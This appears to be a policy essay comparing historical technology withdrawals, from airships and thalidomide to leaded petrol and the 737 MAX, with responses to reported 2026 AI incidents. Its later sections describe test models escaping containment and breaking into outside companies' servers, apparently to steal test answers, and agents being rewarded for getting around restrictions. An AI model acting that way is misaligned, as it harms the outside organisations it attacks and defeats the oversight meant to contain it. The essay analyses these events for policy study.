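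A dangerous AI model can be easier to withdraw than a reactor because its replacement arrives sooner. A reactor takes years to build and can run for 40 to 60 years, so when construction stopped in the United States, the country kept using its old reactors for decades. AI developers release new models within months, and a company can give up a dangerous model with little loss if a better one is about to appear. Halting new development would remove that replacement and might make companies more reluctant to give up the models they had.

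Suspensions may also be easier to reverse for AI than for nuclear power. Japanese utilities have spent years and a great deal of money maintaining and strengthening idle reactors and keeping trained staff. A developer can store a withdrawn model cheaply and switch it on again in hours if it still has suitable computers. Officials could therefore be more willing to suspend a model after an accident, and the suspension could be less likely to last.

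Japan's shutdown depended heavily on the rule that reactors must stop for regular inspections. Once a reactor had stopped, somebody had to take responsibility for starting it again, and for years few people would. An AI model that passes its first safety checks usually faces no such stop, so if officials put off a decision after an accident, the model would keep running.

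## Other technologies that were banned or kept after disasters

Different kinds of power station all make the same electricity, which helped Germany and Japan do without their reactors. Other technologies can be harder to replace. People gave up passenger airships, the drug thalidomide, CFC gases and leaded petrol. They kept the Boeing 737 MAX and deepwater oil drilling. Gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, also continued after COVID-19, until the United States stopped funding the riskiest kinds in July 2026.

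### Airships and thalidomide

The German airship *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing in New Jersey on 6 May 1937. Its hydrogen burned in about half a minute, and 36 people died, including 35 of the 97 on board. Newsreel cameras filmed the fire. Germany's other passenger airship, the *Graf Zeppelin*, was then flying home from Brazil. It landed two days later and never carried a paying passenger again.

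Engineers knew that airships would be safer filled with helium, which doesn't burn. The *Hindenburg*'s designers had wanted to use it, but the United States controlled nearly all the world's supply and wouldn't sell any to Nazi Germany. A sister ship made 30 flights on hydrogen in 1938 and 1939, many for propaganda. It took no paying passengers, and the German government scrapped it in 1940.

Few travellers missed the airships. The *Hindenburg* carried fewer than 3,000 passengers in 1936, its first year. Ocean liners were slower but had plenty of room, and Pan American began flying passengers across the Atlantic by aeroplane in 1939. Aeroplanes would probably have replaced airships soon anyway, so the fire may have ended airship travel only a few years early. Britain had already given up on large airships after a crash killed 48 people in 1930. A German company has offered sightseeing flights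 in small helium airships since 2001, but nobody has resumed ocean crossings.

Thalidomide had far more users. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957 without testing it on pregnant women, and doctors in 46 countries prescribed it to women who were or became pregnant. More than 10,000 babies were born with severe deformities, and thousands of pregnancies ended in miscarriage.

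The first public warning about thalidomide came in December 1960, when a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, asked in the *British Medical Journal* whether it was damaging patients' nerves. The drug stayed on sale. In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz told its manufacturer, Grünenthal, that it seemed to cause birth defects. Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany within two weeks, just after a newspaper printed the allegation. Canada did not withdraw it until March 1962.

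Thalidomide was one of West Germany's most popular sedatives, but its users didn't depend on it much because other pills also helped people sleep. Some of those pills, however, were more dangerous in an overdose.

For some other patients, doctors had no good alternative to thalidomide. In 1964 a doctor in Jerusalem gave it to a leprosy patient who couldn't sleep, and found that it relieved the patient's painful skin sores. The United States approved it for this complication of leprosy in 1998 and for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in 2006. American doctors and pharmacies must register to supply it, and women who could become pregnant must take regular pregnancy tests and use contraception. The drug is still as dangerous to a foetus, but these patients would lose much more without it than people with insomnia did. In Brazil, where doctors use thalidomide widely against leprosy, more babies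 have been born with the same deformities despite controls.

### CFCs and leaded petrol

The American engineer Thomas Midgley introduced lead in petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). CFCs are not flammable or toxic, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation.

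Governments first banned CFCs where they were easiest to replace. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978 but still allowed them in refrigeration, which had no good alternative. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring. Two years later, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As chemical companies developed substitutes, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Asthma inhalers took longer because companies had to test new versions on patients, and Americans could buy CFC inhalers until 2013.

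The Montreal Protocol restricted the production and trade of CFCs but did not force anyone to give up a refrigerator that already contained them. Households kept theirs until they wore out, then bought ones without CFCs. The phase-out was therefore closer to a development halt than to a withdrawal. A comparable rule for AI would forbid companies to sell a dangerous kind of model to new customers but let existing customers keep theirs until they replaced it.

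Lead took even longer to remove from petrol. Peter Newman describes its history in a chapter of Koretsky and Stegmaier's *Technologies in Decline* (2023). Oil companies began adding lead to American petrol in 1921 to stop engines from knocking, and experts knew within a few years that it endangered health. By the late 1970s researchers had linked high lead levels in children's milk teeth to lower IQ and shorter attention spans. Leaded petrol was then releasing about 280,000 tonnes of lead a year, compared with 2,000 tonnes from all natural sources.

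The car industry had adapted to lead before the phase-out of leaded petrol began. Engine makers relied on lead particles to seal the valves, and refineries produced petrol that needed the additive. The United States took the first step in 1972 by requiring that unleaded petrol be available. The catalytic converter, which reduces smog, then gave carmakers their own reason to change, because lead ruins it. Japan completed its phase-out in 1986. Australia required converters on new cars from 1986 but let older cars use leaded petrol until 2002. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for road use, stopped in July 2021.

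Newman blames much of the delay on the additive's main producer, which told governments and motorists that older cars needed lead, and on weak governments that believed it. But owners could fix the problem with better valves and pistons. Newman campaigned against leaded petrol for decades and is not neutral about the companies, but the dates alone show how slowly people gave up a product that was poisoning children and had a cheap replacement. Some small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

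In both cases, evidence accumulated while companies developed or adopted alternatives, and no single terrible event forced the technology out of use. Lead did its damage gradually over a century. The discovery of the ozone hole was sudden, but nobody could trace particular deaths to the hole.

### The 737 MAX and the Deepwater Horizon

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused the plane's software to push its nose down repeatedly. American regulators told airlines to make sure pilots knew how to respond, Boeing started working on a fix, and the planes kept flying. The regulators estimated in an internal analysis that the MAX might crash about 15 more times over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software.

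Less than five months later, the same software brought down an Ethiopian Airlines plane and killed another 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the United States followed two days after that. This fits Kingdon's observation about second accidents.

American regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and made it easier for pilots to override, and airlines had to give pilots new simulator training. Passenger flights resumed in December 2020, although Chinese airlines waited until January 2023. The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion. It affected travellers much less, because airlines had only 387 of the planes, under 2% of the world's airliners, and could use older models. The COVID-19 pandemic then sharply reduced air travel. When a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in January 2024, regulators grounded 171 planes and let them return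 within about three weeks.

By contrast, the response to the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster mostly affected future production. An explosion on the drilling rig in April 2010 killed 11 people, and oil leaked into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. Five weeks after the explosion, the US government announced a six-month moratorium on drilling new deepwater wells. Platforms already producing oil kept running, and deepwater fields in the Gulf continued to supply roughly a quarter of the country's crude. In the terms used for AI, the moratorium was a development halt, although people often cite it as a case of a dangerous technology being stopped.

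Even the halt met strong resistance. In June, Judge Martin Feldman blocked it, asking whether all aeroplanes are dangerous because one was. The government issued a revised moratorium in July and lifted it in October, seven weeks early. It granted the first new permit in February 2011, after companies showed that they could contain a similar leak. Oil production in the Gulf fell by about a fifth between 2010 and 2013, partly because companies drilled fewer wells, but reached a record in 2019.

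After the *Deepwater Horizon* explosion, officials argued for suspending deepwater drilling because other rigs used similar equipment and the industry couldn't handle a second spill. Judge Feldman still found their case too weak. A government that tried to withdraw a whole class of AI systems would face the same question he raised about whether one failure justifies stopping everything similar.

### Gain-of-function research after COVID-19

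Gain-of-function researchers alter viruses and other pathogens, for example by making them spread more easily or infect new species. They usually do this to predict how pathogens might evolve or to prepare vaccines. Some people suspect that such work in Wuhan, China, started the COVID-19 pandemic, while others think the virus came from animals. In 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization reported that most of the available evidence supported an animal origin, but that the group couldn't rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the necessary information.

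Soares thought it a bad sign for AI that this research continued. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It adds that the most dangerous experiments should have been banned whatever the origin of COVID-19. Few scientists do them and society has gained little from them, so even a remote chance that they had killed millions should have been enough. The pandemic killed perhaps 20 million people, so a 5% chance of a laboratory origin would still imply a million expected deaths from the research.

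The objection is that a disaster can't easily turn people against a technology they don't blame for it. Those who believe that the virus came from animals may even want more research on dangerous viruses, to prepare for the next one. This resembles the argument that cyberattacks with AI make defensive AI more necessary. On this view, many people took the pandemic as a warning about something other than laboratories, so governments weren't ignoring a warning about laboratories.

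An earlier episode supports this objection. In 2014 an American government laboratory may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, a shipment mistakenly contained a deadly flu virus, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom. Nobody fell ill, but the facts were undisputed. By October the White House had paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS, a pause that lasted three years. These harmless accidents led to a halt more quickly than COVID-19 did, because their cause was known while the pandemic's was disputed. COVID-19 is therefore a fair test of how people respond when the cause stays in dispute, as it might after an AI disaster, but a poor test of how they would respond to a clear case.

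In May 2024 the White House expanded the range of pathogen experiments that need special review. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the pandemic and concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan spurred the change, but the new rules were narrower than a proposal from the year before. Supporters quoted on a Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health page called the rules the clearest in the world for this kind of science, but wanted Congress to extend them to research without government funding.

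In May 2025 President Trump, whose administration had publicly blamed a laboratory leak for the pandemic, ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for potentially dangerous projects. On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced the 2024 rules with a policy that prohibits federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition. Research counts as dangerous if it could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing one of seven results, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it to resist vaccines or recreating an extinct one. If such a result is merely possible, an independent board must review the project first. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

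Private companies can still do the research with their own money. The United States Government acknowledges that stopping them would take new legislation, but it requires institutions with federal funding to report any such privately funded work every year. The policy also exempts most purely computational work, even if scientists use software to design new pathogens.

Scientists disagree about how much useful work the policy will stop. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology (now ASM) expects it to weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed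 Reviews*. Its effect will depend largely on guidance that funding agencies were due to issue by mid-November. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and the review system are in place.

International rules are much weaker. The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons but allows research for peaceful purposes, and it has no inspectors. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* (Pannu, Palmer and colleagues, 2022) cites WHO guidance on the continuing lack of awareness and oversight in many countries. The American policy withholds federal money from research in "countries of concern" and requires federally funded work elsewhere abroad to meet American standards, but a foreign laboratory with its own funding can ignore both rules.

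By late 2026, one government had restricted this research, six and a half years after the pandemic began and only after its leaders had decided what caused the pandemic. It was therefore no longer a simple case of people keeping a dangerous technology. Because the restriction applies to research, it is better evidence about halting AI development than about withdrawing AI from people who use it.

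### Four possible explanations

| Case | Harm | Use beforehand | Replacement | Response | Time taken | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger airships | 36 deaths | A few thousand passengers a year | Liners, then aeroplanes | Service ended | Two days | Not on ocean routes |
| Thalidomide | Over 10,000 babies with deformities | Dozens of countries | Other sedatives | Withdrawal | Two weeks in West Germany, months elsewhere | Yes, for a few diseases |
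| CFCs | Damage to the ozone layer | Refrigerators, sprays and foams worldwide | New chemicals, after some years | Production ban in stages | 22 years in rich countries, 36 in poorer ones | No |
| Leaded petrol | Brain damage, early deaths | Most of the world's cars | Unleaded petrol | Bans country by country | 49 years | No |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 346 deaths | 387 planes | Older planes | Suspension and repair | Three days to ground, 20 months to return | Yes |
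| Deepwater drilling | 11 deaths, a vast oil spill | A quarter of US crude oil | Imports and other oilfields | Halt to new wells | Five weeks to begin, under five months to end | Yes |
| Gain-of-function research | Disputed link to a pandemic | A small research field | Safer kinds of research | US federal funding ban | Six and a half years | Not by December 2026 |

*The times for CFCs run from the 1974 warning, and those for leaded petrol from the first American rule in 1972.*

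A ready substitute helps explain most of the withdrawals. Governments removed CFCs from spray cans, refrigerators and inhalers in roughly the order that replacements became available. But a substitute does not guarantee that a withdrawal will be permanent or quick. Airlines could have replaced the 737 MAX with older planes or bought from Airbus, but they resumed flying it. Drivers could buy unleaded petrol for decades before the last countries banned leaded petrol.

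Clear attribution matters less than much of the writing on warning shots suggests. Investigators established what had gone wrong with the 737 MAX and the *Deepwater Horizon*, and both the aircraft and deepwater drilling returned, partly because engineers knew what to fix. Investigators never agreed on what set fire to the *Hindenburg*, yet passenger airship travel ended within days. After an AI disaster, people might support withdrawal if they are sure that AI was to blame but don't know what went wrong. A precise diagnosis would make a repair easier to defend. AI companies often can't provide that diagnosis, so strict conditions for return might be harder to meet for a suspended model than they were for the MAX.

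A narrow target makes it easier to act quickly. Regulators could ground the Boeing 737 MAX within days because the rest of aviation could keep running. However, the MAX returned to service, while Cruise's robotaxis, also a narrow target, did not. CFCs were a much broader target, used in several large industries, and governments still got rid of them. A narrow target seems to affect how fast people act more than how long the result lasts.

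Collingridge's dilemma emphasises early timing, which fits the cases of airships and thalidomide well. Thalidomide had been on sale for only four years when it was withdrawn. But the MAX returned even though regulators had grounded it less than two years after it entered service. Leaded petrol had been on sale for half a century before the United States took the first step against it.

Whether a technology could be fixed fits these seven cases better than any of the four factors above. Nobody could make lead harmless or stop thalidomide from damaging a foetus, but Boeing could rewrite its software. Airships would have been safer with helium, but Germany couldn't get it. This factor doesn't fit every case outside these seven, since Germany closed its nuclear reactors without finding any new fault that needed repair.

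The results also depend on how one defines the technology. Drivers kept their cars after governments banned leaded petrol, and households kept refrigerators after CFCs were phased out. Anyone who counts the car as the technology would call unleaded petrol a patch rather than a withdrawal. None of the four withdrawals deprived large numbers of people of a service they relied on. These precedents are therefore much better evidence that people would give up a particular AI model than that they would give up AI altogether.

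### Why seven cases can't give a rate

People gave up four of the seven technologies more or less permanently. But these are famous cases, not a random sample, and a technology's disappearance can help make a disaster famous. The 57% share is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance that a disaster will force a technology out of use.

Suppose that 200 technologies cause serious disasters, and people withdraw 20 of them and repair the other 180. Historians write about half of the withdrawals but only a tenth of the repairs, because withdrawals make better stories. A reader who collects every published case will find 10 withdrawals and 18 repairs, and may conclude that withdrawal follows 36% of disasters, when the true figure is 10%. Reading more won't correct the error, because historians didn't write about the other repairs.

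Writers on either side can choose precedents that support their view. Soares chose COVID-19 to show that governments respond badly to warnings, while lc, who expected a strong response to an AI disaster, chose Three Mile Island. Each precedent helps show how a response can happen, but neither writer set out to count counterexamples.

Hand-picked cases can still refute a general claim. The 737 MAX shows that hundreds of deaths with a clear cause don't always end a product, and leaded petrol shows that people can eventually remove something nearly every driver uses. To estimate how often either result occurs, a researcher would need to choose the disasters before looking at their outcomes.

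### Larger studies of withdrawal and decline

Medicine has the best records of products that companies and regulators withdrew. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched medical databases, regulators' websites and textbooks and found 462 medicines withdrawn because of side effects between 1953 and 2013, most often liver damage. In 72% of cases, the supporting evidence consisted of anecdotal reports.

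Thalidomide was therefore not unusual in being withdrawn before anyone had run a large study. Withdrawing a medicine on weak evidence is reasonable if patients have others to choose from. Onakpoya and colleagues looked only for withdrawn medicines, so their list can't show what share of harmful medicines stayed on sale. A medicine can also be withdrawn in some countries and stay on sale in others. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* compares withdrawal records with the lists of medicines that governments consider most important, and some medicines appear in both.

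*A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016) comes closer to giving a rate, although it was meant to test whether technical progress reduces the use of materials. It tracked 69 raw materials from 1960 to 2010, which were not selected by outcome. Total use fell for only six of them. Use of asbestos, beryllium, mercury and thallium fell because of legal limits on toxic substances. Wool and tellurium were probably replaced by substitutes.

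On this evidence, restrictions reduced the total use of about 6% of materials over half a century. This figure doesn't measure the chance of withdrawal after a disaster, because many of the 69 materials presumably never caused one. It also leaves out materials that were banned from particular products but whose total use didn't fall. For example, nearly every country took lead out of petrol during those years, but the world used more lead than before because of demand for batteries. The result does suggest that governments seldom reduce the total use of an established material, even though they can remove it from particular products.

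Research on deliberate phase-outs has grown quickly but hasn't filled this gap. Rinscheid (2021), in *Phase out in sustainability transitions*, defines a phase-out as a policy intended to end a specific technology, substance, process or practice that people consider harmful. In another chapter of *Technologies in Decline*, Rinscheid, Trencher and Rosenbloom reviewed 868 publications on phase-outs. They found that studies of ozone mostly describe international agreements, while studies of threats to health often describe national bans. They coded only titles, abstracts and keywords, and warned that the results may reflect academic fashion as much as policy. They concluded that researchers had no widely accepted theory of phase-outs and needed to compare the conditions for them systematically. *Decline processes in technological innovation systems*, a study of energy technologies, also notes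 the lack of a systematic analysis of what drives decline.

*Decline by design* (Trencher, Duygan and colleagues, 2025) compared 233 climate policies from ten industrialised countries with high emissions. Some of the policies targeted a polluting technology directly, for example through a ban or a tax. Others required or paid for a replacement, such as heat pumps in place of oil boilers. The researchers found only limited evidence that the direct approach worked better. Under both approaches, policies with stricter rules, faster timetables and wider geographic coverage were associated with larger estimated cuts in emissions.

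This supports the lesson of CFCs, that building a replacement can be as important as banning the original. But the sample consists of policies that governments reported to the United Nations, so it leaves out proposals they rejected. It also concerns a slow, well-understood harm, for which governments can plan over decades. Trencher and colleagues note that such transitions typically take that long. A government that had to decide within days whether to switch off a faulty AI system could use only replacements that already existed.

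## What followed the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable research prototype.

Similar disclosures followed. Anthropic reported on 30 July that its Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests, and Meta disclosed a case of its own on 5 August. According to a news report quoted by Willison, Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

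In *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, Kahn and Forlini (2026) quote several experts who hoped that the Hugging Face break-in would finally make governments act. One of them, Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, called it "a clear warning shot". OpenAI used the same term in August.

Nobody died in any of these incidents. The known harm was stolen data and the work of cleaning up, which is far too little destruction to meet Bensinger's definition of a warning shot. The incidents are evidence of whether people give up AI they are using after a near miss, but not of what they would do after mass deaths, which is the case that lc and the other LessWrong forecasters had in mind.

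### OpenAI's repairs, and the one model it shut down

OpenAI had patched part of the problem before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents caused an outage on an internal system on 4 July. The security team blocked the weakness it had found, and testing resumed. Other staff had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, but the people handling the outage did not know how much that mattered. By 8 July agents were online again, and within days they were inside Hugging Face. This illustrates the danger that the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement describes, in which a company repairs a fault without finding its cause.

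Most of OpenAI's work after the disclosure was also patching, though much more thorough. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company first stopped frontier models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let the work resume piece by piece under tighter controls. The company also reported the software flaws to the vendor and worked with the vendor to fix them.

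OpenAI now uses automated monitoring for every test and every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) where a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

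OpenAI deactivated the research prototype, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. This was a withdrawal, since the company gave no date for the prototype's return. It caused almost no disruption because OpenAI had never meant to release the prototype and no customer had used it.

The company also had the security firm CrowdStrike check its account of what the models had done, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate why they had done it. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained in a letter to OpenAI that the investigators had received six days of supervised access and could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July (Casar, 2026). That period excluded the first warning signs in May and the last week of the incident, when agents got deep into OpenAI's own systems.

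OpenAI also slowed the development of new models. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It delayed a model called Astra, although Astra had played no part in the break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns.

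It is hard to say how much of the slowdown was a response to the incident. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company had separately found signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, and its policy required a pause in that case. Yet a week later, OpenAI listed the delay to its training runs as part of its response to the incident. Both accounts may be true, but the pause would be stronger evidence about the effect of warning shots if Astra had not shown those signs.

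### Sol apparently stayed on sale

GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model in the Hugging Face incident that the public could use, so it is the best test of whether the incident led to withdrawal. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that OpenAI had released it widely on 9 July. In its August account, OpenAI said that the events had not affected its products' functionality or availability, so Sol appears to have stayed on sale throughout.

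If adoption decides whether a model is withdrawn, it is a little surprising that OpenAI did not withdraw Sol. The model had been on general sale for twelve days when OpenAI made its disclosure. Few businesses could have reorganised their work around it in that time, and they had older models and rival products to fall back on, so withdrawing it would have disrupted users very little.

But withdrawal might have prevented very little harm. OpenAI had switched off some of Sol's safeguards for the test to find out what the model could do. After the incident, the company measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings during the same kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. If that figure is right, the version on sale was already much safer than the one that misbehaved.

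The figure comes from OpenAI, which had a product to defend. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that during its own tests, agents running on Sol had twice taken unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services. These were again tests of hacking ability, so they don't establish how Sol behaved for ordinary customers.

A model can lose users even while it remains on sale. Jake Williams, a security researcher quoted by Kahn and Forlini, suspected that OpenAI had simply failed to control its own laboratory, and asked why any business would trust the company with sensitive data again. Customers who agreed could have left before OpenAI or the government acted.

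### Anthropic's argument from its newest model

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It arranged to discuss an independent review with METR, and promised closer monitoring of tests and stricter checks on the firms that help run them.

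Two of the three Claude models involved, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, were products rather than prototypes. Anthropic's list of changes did not include withdrawing either. Like OpenAI, Anthropic said the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour.

The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, and they responded differently as evidence mounted that this was false. Opus 4.7, the oldest, kept attacking after its written reasoning showed it had recognised a real company's system. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic warned against reading much into three uncontrolled cases, but said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better.

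This is close to what the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement predicted companies would say after a failure, that a more capable AI would have done better. OpenAI made a similar case when it eventually released its delayed model as GPT-6 Astra. In the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), it called the model better aligned than Sol. These claims may well be correct, but they would be a reason for customers to replace Opus 4.7 or Sol with a newer, more capable model.

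Sources conflict on whether Anthropic also paused training that summer. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, says that the events led to a temporary halt. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Both companies were slowing or staging some releases, Axios added, "but neither is stopping." Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control. It weakened that promise in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

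The model in Meta's test was Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had promoted as its best for practical coding. Meta blamed a mistake by Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test. Irregular had also run the tests in Anthropic's three cases, and it agreed that the problem was the same as in those. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that Irregular denied the model had escaped from anything or done anything sophisticated. If the cause was how one contractor had set up its computers, the obvious remedy was to correct the setup.

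### Letters from Congress and the states

American politicians from both parties responded quickly. Two House members unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act the day after OpenAI's disclosure, so they had probably been working on it already. This again fits Birkland's point that a crisis revives existing proposals. The letters that followed were mostly requests for information.

The first came from the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity. In a letter of 31 July, published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they asked OpenAI for a briefing. They worried that the company's controls had failed and that it had not noticed in time. They also raised the opposite problem, that safety restrictions on AI models can stop defenders from using them to investigate an attack.

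Fifteen Republican state attorneys general were much angrier. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's office (2026), they accused OpenAI of "unprecedented and alarming misconduct" and said its "dangerous products" might pose an imminent risk to their citizens. They told the company to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers, and demanded that it stop its internal hacking tests until it could show that they would be run safely.

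That demand for a suspension is the closest any of these officials came to asking OpenAI to switch something off, but it applied to tests inside the company. The attorneys general called the products dangerous but did not ask OpenAI to stop selling them. Suspending the tests could even have left the public worse informed about those products, since companies use such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release.

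On 10 August Casar and 28 other House Democrats sent OpenAI a list of 23 questions and asked it to publish its logs. They asked whether OpenAI was using the same models internally for other purposes and whether forthcoming models shared the abilities behind the incident (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). None of the questions was about taking Sol off the market. The signatories wanted Congress to investigate and pass federal safety rules. Casar also asked the Speaker of the House to call the heads of the largest AI companies to public hearings, and 22 members wrote separately to Anthropic (Becker's Hospital Review, *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents*).

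In a separate letter to Meta, Sen. Blunt Rochester's office (2026) asked how the company contained models during tests and who had the authority to reduce their safeguards.

Alabama went further than the other states when its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's office, 2026). Unlike a letter, a subpoena is legally binding, but this one too sought answers about the break-in and would not by itself stop anyone from using a model. OpenAI replied to Casar on 31 August, mostly by pointing to reports that it and others had already published. He called the response insufficient and gave the company another two weeks.

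Officials had to ask for information partly because the law did not require companies to provide it. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo for policymakers by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, concludes that the break-in probably fell below the reporting thresholds in the AI safety laws of California, Illinois and New York. Outsiders depended on the information the companies chose to publish.

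Nobody tried to withdraw Sol, probably because most officials saw the incident as a failure in OpenAI's laboratory. The attorneys general wanted the tests to stop, and members of Congress wanted to know who had been monitoring the tests. A lack of power doesn't fully explain why officials didn't try, because the federal government had forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model only weeks earlier.

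### Was the fault in the models or the laboratory?

Kate Klonick, a law professor, defends that interpretation in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026), which describes three reactions to the incident. Enthusiasts thought it showed how good AI had become. People worried about human extinction agreed, and were alarmed. A third group, including many security specialists, thought it mainly showed how badly OpenAI had run its test.

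Klonick mostly agrees with the third group. OpenAI had lowered its safeguards and failed to contain the models, and a company that describes this as a story about extraordinarily capable AI is advertising its product while apologizing. Klonick wants compulsory incident reports, independent audits and clear liability for harm to outsiders, and argues that a kill switch would solve the wrong problem. On this reading, withdrawing Sol would be pointless, because the next model tested in the same laboratory could get out in the same way.

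But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own investigation found that training may also have encouraged the behaviour. When the tools they were meant to use weren't working, agents increasingly looked for ways around the restrictions, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. If other companies train their models in similar ways, better-built test environments would hide a tendency that many models share. That would start to justify withdrawing a whole class of models, although customers' safeguards might still keep the tendency in check.

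Some people did not accept that anything important had happened. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the replies its writer received on the social network Bluesky. Some said that the break-in was a marketing stunt, and others that there was nothing to worry about because a program can't have intentions. Platformer answered that a marketing stunt was implausible because OpenAI had lost control of its models for days and the police were involved. The replies came from one journalist's readers on one website, so they can't show how common such views were. But they show that attribution can fail even when the company responsible has confessed, since some people still called the break-in a marketing stunt although nobody disputed that OpenAI's models had done it.

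### The victim wanted fewer restrictions

Hugging Face turned to AI for help after OpenAI's AI attacked it, though it had strong reason to turn against the technology. The leading American models refused some requests from staff investigating the attack, because examining an attack looks much like preparing one. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own servers. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Kahn and Forlini that defenders need models they can customise and run without asking permission. OpenAI also added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted organisations access to its models for cyber defence.

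A week after the disclosure, the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open AI tools for security. Platformer described the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort by members who wanted to prevent limits on open models.

This argument went beyond business. Covino and colleagues called the incident a clear warning shot for policymakers. Their recommendations included better reporting, more work on safety, and giving government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure access to the most capable AI for cyber defence. Their memo shows that people can take a warning shot seriously and still conclude that the country needs more AI in its most sensitive systems.

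It also gives some support to the prediction in *Warning shots for AI existential risk* that cyberattacks would produce little backlash because people want AI for defence. In the Hugging Face case, only restricting a capability led an American company to fall back on a Chinese model during an emergency. A government that withdrew the American models completely would make that more common, unless it could also stop people from using foreign ones.

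Some hostility to AI development followed. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk, renewed a call for an international ban on developing superintelligence and compared frontier models to biological weapons. Like many of the proposals made after Three Mile Island, the ban was aimed at what companies might build next.

### A call to slow down, then an accord to press ahead

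In September the debate moved from the July incidents to the pace of AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the industry needed to slow down, and that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Veiga (2026) reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that two former Anthropic safety researchers had publicly raised concerns a few days before. President Trump played down the need for government checks on AI development the next day, but accepted that some regulation was necessary.

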